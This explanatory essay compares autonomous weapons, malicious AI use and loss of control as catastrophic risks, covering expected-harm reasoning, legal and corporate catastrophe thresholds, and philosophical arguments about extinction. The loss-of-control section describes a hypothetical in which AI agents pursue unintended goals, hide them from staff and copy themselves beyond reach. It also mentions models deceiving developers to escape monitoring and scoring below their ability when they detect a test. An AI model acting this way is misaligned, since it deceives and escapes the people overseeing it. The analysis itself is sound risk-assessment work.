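# Autonomous weapons and mass-casualty risk among catastrophic risks from AI

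## The harms being compared and how priorities are set

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to mass death in several ways. Armies can field weapons that find and strike targets on their own. Someone could use an AI system to help make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. AI systems might also one day act against human interests in a way that people can no longer correct. Foundations, governments and researchers must divide limited money and time among these risks, and people who have spent years on the question disagree about how to do so. Some would give autonomous weapons and malicious use the same priority as any other threat to millions of lives, while others would put most of the effort into risks that could end humanity.

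The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about values, but much of it comes from people using the same words to mean different things.

### Autonomous weapons and other military AI

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. This is close to the wording used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that after a person activates such a weapon, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar signature, and it strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the signature of one type of military vehicle. The person who activated it does not know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. A common example is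 a warship's close-in defence system, which fires at incoming missiles without waiting for a sailor to approve each shot, although a sailor can usually stop it.

A weapon can be autonomous without AI. The ICRC counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons, but it doesn't count a drone that only steers itself or one that locks on to a target a person has already picked.

Military AI is a wider category than autonomous weapons and covers any military use of AI. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* lists autonomous weapons, decision-support tools, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. Three kinds of system within or near this category matter for catastrophic risk, and the arguments about them have little in common.

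Anti-personnel autonomous weapons target people directly. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, distinguishes them from other autonomous weapons. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, Aguirre (2020) worries that one person could use them to kill a great many people without an army. The ICRC objects on legal grounds, because a soldier who surrenders or falls wounded becomes protected at that moment, and a stored target profile is poorly suited to detecting the change. The extent to which these weapons already exist depends on how they are defined. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) still wrote of the dangers of anti-personnel autonomous weapons "if developed", which presumably refers to newer systems, since landmines already exist. In a joint statement that month,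 reported by Al-Monitor (2026), the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president said the world was "dangerously close" to machines autonomously targeting humans.

Autonomous weapons that attack vehicles, ships, missiles or other machines are already in service. According to the ICRC, armed forces mostly use them against plainly military objects and away from civilians. Aguirre finds attacks on crewed vehicles less troubling in themselves because the people killed are more likely to be soldiers. The larger concern with these weapons is escalation. When two sides' machines fight each other, each side can exploit predictable behaviour in the other's weapons, so both have a reason to make their own harder to predict, even for their own commanders. The machines may also react too quickly for anyone to intervene, and very effective missile defences could upset nuclear deterrence. People who fear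 a massacre by drones and people who fear an accidental nuclear war may therefore be worried about different autonomous weapons, and a ban on anti-personnel weapons alone would do little to address the risk of accidental war.

Decision-support systems analyse data and advise people, who then decide. For example, software may sort surveillance images and propose targets to an officer. The ICRC excludes these systems from its definition of autonomous weapons, and Aguirre also sets them aside. The typical danger is that people rely too much on unreliable output. An early-warning system that wrongly reported a missile launch could do more damage than any drone.

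### Malicious use and loss of control

Malicious use is the deliberate use of an AI system by people to cause harm. For example, a person who wants to start a pandemic but lacks the training might turn to an AI model for help with the steps where they would otherwise fail. The model's "uplift" is how much it increases that person's ability to cause harm, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes how this harm could occur with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in three steps: a model has the relevant capabilities, someone releases an agent, and mass injury and death follow. Chin classifies the harm as intentional, caused by humans and fairly direct.

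Most malicious use of AI does not risk mass casualties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of general-purpose AI, also classes criminal activity, manipulation and cyberattacks as malicious use. Fraud with a cloned voice is one example, and no one expects it to cause a mass-casualty event. Figures for malicious use in general are therefore little help in estimating mass-casualty risk.

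Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them. Suppose a company lets AI agents run its data centres. The agents pursue a goal that nobody intended, hide this from the staff, and copy themselves to computers the company does not own, so switching off the originals does not stop them. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says such scenarios may occur if systems develop the ability to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. In a gradual version, a society might hand more and more of its economy to AI until it cannot take it back, without any AI rebelling.

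An AI system can misbehave without humans losing control of it. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact, recounts how the chatbot Grok praised Hitler in July 2025 after engineers at its developer, xAI, told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Nobody at the company wanted that result, but the engineers could still change the instructions. Published definitions of loss of control differ on how bad the outcome must be and how soon it might arrive, so two estimates of its probability may refer to different events.

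The categories also overlap. A terrorist attack with autonomous drones is both malicious use and a use of autonomous weapons. The ICRC places military cyber operations under military AI, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* places cyberattacks under malicious use. The ICRC also writes of a "loss of human control" over force whenever a weapon picks its own target. This is a much weaker condition than the one above, since the army may still be able to switch the weapon off. Adding up the harm from each category separately therefore risks counting some deaths twice.

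### Expected harm

The usual way to compare a likely harm with an unlikely but larger one is by expected harm: the probability of each outcome multiplied by its harm, summed over all outcomes. With $p_i$ for the probability of outcome $i$ and $h_i$ for its harm,

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_i p_i h_i$$

Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the number of deaths it would cause. Suppose an attack that would kill 1 million people has a 10 percent chance of happening. Its expected harm is 100,000 deaths. An event that would kill all 8 billion people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening has an expected harm of 800,000 deaths. The second event is eight times worse on this measure, even though it will almost certainly never happen, and even before counting the future generations that extinction would prevent. But if its true probability is 1 in 100,000, its expected harm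 falls to 80,000 deaths, which is less than that of the attack. There are no past human extinctions from which to estimate this probability, so an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

Aguirre and Kyle Bogosian, a critic of the campaign against autonomous weapons, each estimated how these weapons could change the number of people killed in war. Aguirre puts the toll of a large-scale nuclear war at 1 to 7 billion deaths in the first year, and cites estimates of its probability over the next few decades that range from about 0.5 to 20 percent. If autonomous weapons raised that probability by a tenth of its value, say from 5 to 5.5 percent, the expected number of additional deaths would be between about 500,000 and 150 million. Bogosian replied in the comments that wars involving states were killing about 87,000 people a year, and that if automation cut that by a quarter, it would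 save some 650,000 lives over three decades.

Bogosian accepts that a one-tenth increase in the probability of nuclear war would outweigh the lives saved, but thinks that figure is too pessimistic and that the true values for nuclear war are towards the low end of Aguirre's ranges. At the bottom of those ranges, Bogosian's saving is slightly larger than Aguirre's cost. Almost anywhere else, the expected nuclear deaths far exceed the lives saved. With a 5 percent baseline probability and 2 billion deaths, a rise to about 5.03 percent is enough to cancel all 650,000 lives saved. The size of the increase therefore hardly matters compared with whether there is one at all, which the arithmetic cannot show. Bogosian suspects that the probability would fall, because military incidents escalate less readily when fewer humans are among the first losses.

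### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Expected harm measures how big a problem is. A funder also needs to know what the next dollar would do about it, and a huge problem may be one on which money achieves nothing. The standard tool for this is the framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014. That version is a product of three ratios:

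$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{share of problem solved}}{\text{proportional increase in resources}} \times \frac{\text{proportional increase in resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

The ratios are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The middle terms cancel, which leaves good done per extra dollar. Here are two imaginary problems, one ten times larger than the other:

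| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved by solving all of it | 1 million | 10 million |
| Importance: lives saved per 1% solved | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Tractability: share solved by doubling resources | 5% | 1% |
| Present spending per year | 100 million dollars | 1 billion dollars |
| Neglectedness: increase from 1 million extra dollars | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share solved by that million | 0.05% | 0.001% |
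| Lives saved by that million | 500 | 100 |

The smaller problem is the better buy by a factor of five, because it is easier to make progress on and fewer people are working on it. (The table treats progress as a straight line. A logarithmic curve would raise both results by about the same factor and leave the comparison alone.)

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores the three factors on a logarithmic scale, so users add the scores instead of multiplying them, and two extra points mean ten times the effect. It also scores tractability by expected value, so a 10 percent chance of solving a whole problem gets the same score as a certain 10 percent reduction. This rule helps efforts that will probably achieve little but might achieve a lot, such as a global treaty or a technical breakthrough in controlling AI.

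Neglectedness is used in setting priorities because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so returns diminish as more resources are added. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that progress is about ten times harder on a problem with ten times the resources. A treaty may not follow this pattern, because half the necessary signatures could be worth very little and the last few a great deal. The EA Forum page notes that Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage", which can account for constant or increasing returns.

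80,000 Hours warns that scale and neglectedness must refer to the same problem, and the easiest mistake in comparing the three AI risks is to change the problem's boundaries partway through. Aguirre calls autonomous weapons relatively neglected because few organisations campaign on them. That is fair for the treaty campaign, but much of Aguirre's case for the issue's importance rests on nuclear war, which governments and institutes have worked to prevent for decades. A consistent comparison would either count that work when judging neglectedness or count only the nuclear risk that autonomous weapons add when judging importance.

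People can make a similar mistake with loss of control. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, which sounds tiny. But AI companies also have commercial reasons to build systems that do what customers ask, and that effort is hard to count. 80,000 Hours advises counting only direct effort, and rating a problem as less tractable when others are already making progress on it. If "loss of control" is defined as everything that could go wrong once AI surpasses people, its importance becomes enormous, but today's researchers may be able to influence only a small part of it.

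### Three answers

People who compare these harms take roughly three positions, one of which is to rank extinction first. 80,000 Hours asks readers to compare a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. For people alive today, the second war is only about 1 percent worse, but it is far worse if future generations count. The organisation therefore gives priority to existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. It puts loss of control and the use of AI to concentrate power at the top of its list. Malicious use still ranks high where it could produce an engineered pandemic with no obvious limit on deaths.

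Another approach is to weigh all mass-casualty risks together. On this view, a war or epidemic that kills tens of millions is a reason to act in its own right, whether or not humanity would recover. Extinction-level risks are weighed in the same way, by their probability and death toll. The layout of Chin's paper suits this approach, though the paper does not argue for any ranking. It lists CBRN weapons, cyber offence, sudden and gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk side by side, and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk.

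The remaining position accepts that extinction matters most and gives weight to war and misuse because they could lead to it. Aguirre describes international instability as a risk factor, a condition that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. Autonomous weapons could therefore deserve attention even if they never killed very many people directly, because they might start a larger war. Aguirre adds that agreeing on limits for such weapons would be practice for governing far more capable AI, since many of the same rival states and militaries would be involved. Bogosian doubts this, and asks what the treaty against landmines has taught anyone about coordinating on advanced AI. Aguirre thinks the Biological Weapons Convention is the better comparison.

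## Where laws, companies and researchers set the threshold for catastrophe

Legislators, companies and researchers set the threshold for "catastrophic" anywhere from about 50 casualties to the end of humanity's future. Two people can therefore agree that AI poses a catastrophic risk while thinking of events that differ in size by a factor of millions.

### From 50 casualties to extinction

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers of advanced AI models to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines that risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological,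 radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

Under California's AI safety law, serious injuries count as much as deaths, so an incident that kills nobody can qualify as catastrophic. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* omits the injuries and refers only to more than fifty deaths. The law covers only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and Brookings estimates that it applies to about five to eight companies.

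New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same definition, but its first version differed. The text that the governor signed in December 2025, available in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, and did not list evading control as a separate route to that harm. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor then negotiated an amendment with lawmakers and signed it in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lowers the number to more than 50 and adds evasion of control. An earlier draft of SB 53 had also used 100, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The findings at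 the start of SB 53 give no reason for choosing 50, so the figure looks more like a political choice than the result of a calculation.

The European Union's AI Act sets no casualty figure for catastrophe. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "systemic risk" as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The impact may come from a model's reach or from harm to interests such as public health, security or fundamental rights. One death is enough for a "serious incident". Both definitions come from the original 2024 Act, which legislators amended in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) to simplify its implementation.

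A voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can use to comply with the Act, is more specific than the Act about the kinds of harm. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must always assess four risks under the Code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. The Code still sets no common threshold for the number of deaths. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each company that signs writes its own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk.

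OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A 2026 Delphi study, which questioned a panel of experts over repeated rounds, set its threshold at more than 1 million deaths or 100 billion dollars. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković deliberately drew no exact line between ten thousand deaths, which they would not count as a global catastrophe, and ten million, which they would. Forecasting tournaments have used the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people today, within five years.

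| Definition | People harmed | Money | Causes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | Serious harm to property, no figure | An incident or malfunction of an AI system |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | No figure | No figure | The most capable general-purpose models |
| EU Code of Practice | Each company sets its own tiers | Each company sets its own tiers | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, manipulation, and other risks the company identifies |
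| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than 1 billion dollars | CBRN help, unsupervised crime or cyberattack, evading control |
| RAISE Act as first signed | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | At least 1 billion dollars | CBRN weapons, unsupervised crime |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Capabilities of OpenAI's models |
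| Delphi study (2026) | More than 1 million deaths | More than 100 billion dollars | AI |
| Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) | 10 million deaths count, 10,000 do not | 10 trillion dollars count, 10 billion do not | Any |
| Forecasting tournaments | A tenth of humanity, about 800 million | None | Any |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or permanent loss of most of humanity's potential | None | Any |

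The forecasters' threshold is 16 million times California's. The gap is a little wider still if one remembers that California also counts injuries.

### Which events qualify

The ratio of the money threshold to the death threshold varies widely. It is 20 million dollars per casualty in SB 53, about 100 million in OpenAI's framework, 100,000 in the Delphi study and 1 million in Bostrom and Ćirković's book. A cyberattack that cost 150 billion dollars and killed nobody would therefore be a catastrophe in the Delphi study but probably not for OpenAI, even though the Delphi study sets a much higher death threshold. Comparisons of cyber risk with biological risk need to account for which of the two thresholds an event has crossed.

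An engineered pandemic that killed 20 million people would meet every numerical threshold in the table except the forecasters'. An AI-assisted chemical attack that killed 200 people would meet only the legal ones.

An existential catastrophe does not always meet the lower thresholds. SB 53 requires a single incident, and a gradual loss of control might never produce one. Humanity could lose most of its future potential this way with few deaths. A long war fought with autonomous weapons could also kill a million people without any one incident standing out.

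### What the companies track

Three companies' policies matter most here, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave each developer to set its own capability thresholds. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as of July 2026:

| Risk | Anthropic (April 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
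|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | One threshold, for all CBRN weapons |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Not named in the thresholds | Not named in the thresholds | Part of the CBRN threshold |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Two thresholds | One threshold |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

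Google DeepMind's framework also has a threshold for harmful manipulation.

The companies agree most closely on the lower biological threshold, which each sets at a model that gives real help, mostly with known weapons, to people with modest skills or resources. Anthropic's upper threshold concerns expert teams and harms "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19", so its policy alone covers much of the range from ordinary mass-casualty attacks to global catastrophe. Google DeepMind refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" without giving a number.

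Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold for automated AI research, which a model crosses if it causes AI to progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. The threshold involves no deaths, but they include it as a risk factor because rapid progress could outrun defences against misuse and make loss of control more likely.

The risk categories a company includes in its policy can affect which precautions the policy requires. In April 2026, two new models completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a corporate network, which no earlier model in the comparison had done. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. OpenAI classified its model as "High" risk and introduced safeguards under its framework. Anthropic's framework required no precautions in response because the company had dropped cyberattacks as a category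 two months earlier, though it could still take them voluntarily.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found similar gaps across the industry. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from fields like aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for risks outside their existing categories. For loss of control, companies mostly described open research questions instead of working safeguards. The scores measure written commitments, not what companies do, and some of the frameworks have changed since.

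### Military exclusions

California's SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. The first version of New York's RAISE Act had no such exclusion, but the final version copies California's. The exclusion covers the US military's lawful activity, but not the acts of foreign armies or unlawful acts by the US government. However, both laws place their duties on the developers of large general-purpose models, not on the armies that use them.

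The exclusion in the EU AI Act is broader. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* gives the full text, which says the Act does not apply to AI systems that anyone sells or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on purpose, so a private contractor gets the same exemption as an army. A targeting system that a company builds for an army is exempt, and so is the army's use of a civilian image-recognition system. If the police later use the army's system, the Act applies to that use. A company that sells one system for both civilian and military purposes must comply with the Act, but the army's use of it is still exempt. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law, notes that national security is exempt while public security is not, and that the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

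The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only general-purpose AI, so it excludes a drone that runs a small program for recognising vehicles.

An autonomous weapon could therefore kill 50,000 people in a war without meeting any of the legal definitions of an AI catastrophe above. But if someone let a frontier model direct armed drones without human oversight in a private attack, and the drones killed 60 people, SB 53's clause on unsupervised murder would seem to cover it. The law would not apply if the drones ran on small purpose-built software, as a cheap weapon probably would, because no frontier model would be involved.

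AI laws and company policies mention autonomous weapons less often than most other AI risks, but that is a poor measure of the danger because the exclusions do not rest on any estimate of how many people these weapons might kill. The EU says it excluded military AI because international law is the better framework for regulating lethal force and national security is the responsibility of member states. The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, and states are discussing a separate treaty. Because of the exclusions, however, the emerging system for overseeing catastrophic AI risks, including published safety plans and incident reports, will produce little information about military AI.

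### Estimating expected harm

Because the companies describe their thresholds so differently, Anterola and colleagues try to put them on a common scale. For each route $j$ by which someone might attack, they multiply three quantities:

$$E[H_j] = N_j \times P_j \times h_j$$

Here $N_j$ is the number of attempts per year, $P_j$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $h_j$ is the harm from each success. They calculate this for each route with and without AI assistance, then add up the differences to get the extra harm that AI would be expected to cause in a year.

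Here is an invented example with a single route:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 15 |
| Probability of success | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Deaths per success | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 20 | 90 |

In this example, AI increases attempts by half and triples the success rate, which raises expected deaths to 4.5 times their previous level, an increase of 70 a year. In most years nobody would die, but the chance of at least one successful attack in a year rises from about 1 percent to about 4.4 percent. The 70 is an annual average, so it is not comparable with the threshold of 50 in California's SB 53, which refers to casualties in one incident. Each successful attack would kill 2,000 people, 40 times that threshold.

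Anterola and colleagues also account for how a company releases a model by multiplying the AI-related harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 when anyone can use the model through the company's servers. If careful vetting of users lowered the factor to 0.2, the 70 extra deaths would become 14. If publishing the model for anyone to download and modify raised the factor to 1.5, they would become 105.

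An attacker has to get through several stages, so the probability of success is the product of each stage's probability, given that the earlier ones succeeded. If planning succeeds half the time and three practical stages succeed 10, 10 and 20 percent of the time, the result is the 0.1 percent in the example. An AI model that made planning certain to succeed would only double this, to 0.2 percent. To reach 0.3 percent, it would also have to help with the practical work, for instance by raising one of the 10 percent stages to 15 percent. This is the main reason to doubt that a model's knowledge alone will lead to mass casualties.

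Anterola and colleagues think this reassurance is weaker than it looks, because attackers may have more than one way to complete a practical stage. If two independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19 percent. Laboratory automation and AI design tools may also make the practical stages easier over time.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about 68 billion dollars a year in expected harm from cyberattacks. The inputs are mostly their own illustrative assumptions. They start from worldwide cybercrime damage of about 500 billion dollars a year, which could plausibly be anywhere from 100 billion to 1 trillion, and they count no benefit from AI-assisted defence. About 73 percent of the extra harm comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware. The total is far above the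 1 billion dollars in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but they acknowledge that much of it consists of small crimes that would never meet that definition.

They decline to give a number for biological attacks. There have been effectively no sophisticated modern attempts, nobody has observed the full chain of steps in an attack succeed, and the death toll is hypothetical. Analysts can check estimates of how often hackers succeed against breach reports and simulated networks, but they have nothing comparable for biological attacks. Expert opinion can therefore make the guesses more precise but cannot show whether they are right.

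Tests of AI models do not fill the gap either. Models score close to the maximum on tests of knowledge, and there are few good tests of the practical stages, which matter most. The closest to a test of the whole process is a set of Anthropic trials in which people worked with and without a model's help. Help from Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 1.82 and help from Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of a warning level of 2, but Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. With small samples and no published error margins, these differences could be noise. A model may also score below its ability if it detects a test. Anterola and colleagues therefore say a future threshold should be something like a doubling of the chance of success, driven by help with the practical stages and estimated with the uncertainty carried through the calculation. Nobody has yet collected the expert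 estimates this would need.

The lack of a number means that any precise figure for expected deaths from AI-assisted biological attacks rests mostly on judgement. It should not be taken as evidence that the risk is small.

### Low and high thresholds

One argument for a threshold as low as 50 casualties is that an authority that waited for a million deaths would learn about the danger far too late. In California, though, most of the early warning comes from a separate rule that requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. These include a loss of control that injures even one person, and can include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, even if no one has been harmed. California would therefore still hear about many of these incidents if it raised its catastrophe threshold to 50,000 casualties.

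A better argument for a casualty threshold is that it is easier to enforce. A court can count 51 casualties without having to resolve a company's endless arguments about the word "severe". In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the report it published with that model, Anthropic acknowledged that on a literal reading many existing models already gave "significant help" towards novel chemical and biological weapons. It treated this reading as a flaw in the wording and said it would probably revise the text. A casualty count is harder to reinterpret, although someone still has to predict the casualties before they happen.

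A law with a low threshold can still be weak. Anterola and colleagues point out that SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, not for missing a threshold shared by all companies. New York weakened its law when it lowered the threshold. The first version of the RAISE Act set the threshold at 100, prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to 10 million dollars for a first violation. The final version lowers the threshold to 50, but it drops the prohibition and caps the fine for a first violation at 1 million dollars.

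The case for high thresholds is that attention is limited and some losses are permanent. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, yet few would call aviation a catastrophic risk. Investigators study the wreck, manufacturers change the design, and flying becomes safer. Stelling and colleagues note that such learning may be impossible with AI-enabled biological weapons or loss of control, since the first failure could be irreversible or global. If they are right, there is reason to spend heavily on preventing those failures and leave smaller ones to ordinary regulation.

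It is very hard to tell when a company is approaching a high threshold. Even for attacks that would fall well short of extinction, the biological estimates rest on little evidence. Anterola and colleagues aim their proposed biological threshold at mass-casualty attacks and acknowledge that it would miss attacks large enough to count as catastrophic under SB 53. A high threshold also makes it easier for a company to claim that its model is nowhere near dangerous.

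The low threshold seems right for deciding who must write a safety plan, because it covers both smaller attacks and engineered pandemics and can be tested against real events. It is a poor guide for allocating additional funding, because it puts 51 injuries and the death of half of humanity in the same category.

The choice of threshold matters most for harms that would kill thousands of people and then stop. A drone attack that killed 5,000 people could be a catastrophe under California's and OpenAI's thresholds, but Bostrom and Ćirković would not count it as a global catastrophe.

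## Philosophical arguments about how much worse extinction is than mass death

Most thresholds in laws and company policies count people who are alive when a disaster happens. The main argument for treating extinction as different in kind from mass death is about the people who would otherwise live later. That argument would hold even if extinction killed barely more people than a very bad war.

### Parfit's comparison and its successors

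In the last pages of *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. 80,000 Hours compares the same two wars. Parfit thinks most people see the bigger difference between peace and the 99 percent war, but he believes the difference between the two wars is "very much greater". Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If that possible history lasted a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second, so killing the last 1 percent might destroy nearly all of civilised history.

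Parfit expects two groups to agree that extinction would be much worse than mass death. Classical utilitarians want the largest possible sum of happiness, and extinction would remove most of it. The second group cares little about the sum but values science, art and progress towards a just world, and the highest achievements in all three probably lie in future centuries. The argument therefore doesn't require utilitarianism, which matters because Parfit rejects the simplest utilitarian view of population. On that view, a vast number of people with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of very happy people. Parfit looked for a theory that avoided this "Repugnant Conclusion" and similar problems, but admitted to not having found one.

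Parfit's guess about what most people think has some support. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* cites a survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber in which only 23 percent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

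*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) estimates how many future lives extinction would prevent. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, the future holds $10^{16}$ lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or $10^{-8}$, would then be worth $10^8$ lives, or 100 million. Bostrom considers the estimate of $10^{16}$ conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including them raises it to about $10^{52}$. Bostrom's rule of thumb for people who want to help humanity as a whole is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. On this view, even saving a billion lives would matter more for its effect on humanity's long-term chances than for the lives themselves.

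Bostrom and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, both count some outcomes short of extinction as existential catastrophes. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a dystopia with no way out, but excludes new dark ages, "terrible though they would be", if they would eventually end. By this definition, a war that killed 7 billion people and set civilisation back a thousand years would not be an existential catastrophe. The EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk* notes that Ord offers five moral grounds for caring about these risks: the future, the present, the past, the virtues of a civilisation, and humanity's cosmic significance. Someone who doubts that unborn people matter could still accept some of the others, though none of them yields a number as large as $10^{16}$.

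### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of an attack that would kill 1 million people, a 10 percent chance of a war that would kill 1 billion, and a 1 percent chance of an extinction event that would kill all 8.2 billion people alive.

The expected deaths are 200,000 for the attack, 100 million for the war and 82 million for extinction. If only living people count, the war ranks first, extinction is close behind, and the attack is far below both even though it is the most likely. A small change in the war's estimated death toll could put extinction first. If the war would kill 800 million people instead of 1 billion, its expected deaths would fall to 80 million.

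The attack's position depends on its rare but very large outcomes. Suppose one such attack in a hundred would set off a pandemic that killed 1 billion people. The attack's expected deaths would then rise from 200,000 to about 2.2 million, and about 91 percent of them would come from the pandemic, which has a 0.2 percent probability. Two analysts who agreed about the typical attack could therefore differ by a factor of eleven on its expected harm if only one of them included the pandemic.

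Now suppose that 25 billion more people would be born if none of these events happened. That is a very small number by Bostrom's standards, but Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion people are still to come if birth rates settle below replacement level. The results depend on whether the survivors' descendants make up for the people who died:

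| Event | Living people only | With 25 billion future people, if the population fully recovers | With 25 billion future people, if it never makes up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: 20% chance of 1 million deaths | 200,000 | 200,000 | 810,000 |
| War: 10% chance of 1 billion deaths | 100 million | 100 million | 405 million |
| Extinction: 1% chance of 8.2 billion deaths | 82 million | 332 million | 332 million |

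The figures are expected lives lost, counting both deaths and people who are never born. If the population fully recovers after the war, extinction has the larger expected loss, even with as few as 1.8 billion future people. With Bostrom's figure of $10^{16}$, the expected loss from extinction would be a million times that from the war.

If the population never makes up the loss, the war still ranks first however many future people there are. It would kill about 12 percent of humanity and reduce every later generation by about the same share. A 10 percent chance of that is worse than a 1 percent chance of losing everyone. Thorstad makes a similar point about real demography, citing work by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden. In standard population models, a large war or famine in the coming decades might reduce the number of future lives by a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would,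 but a higher probability could offset that difference.

The case for putting extinction first therefore depends both on counting future people and on the claim that humanity would recover from nearly any other catastrophe.

### Whether civilisation would recover

Parfit assumes that the survivors of the 99 percent war would rebuild, since only then could the war leave the rest of history intact. Let $q$ be the probability that they never do. If nearly all the value at stake lies in the future, going from peace to the 99 percent war loses a share $q$ of it, and going from the 99 percent war to extinction loses the remaining $1-q$. Parfit's ordering is right if $q$ is below one half, but the second difference is "very much greater" only if $q$ is far below one half. Extinction is 100 times as bad as the 99 percent war if $q$ is 1 percent, but only twice as bad if $q$ is 50 percent.

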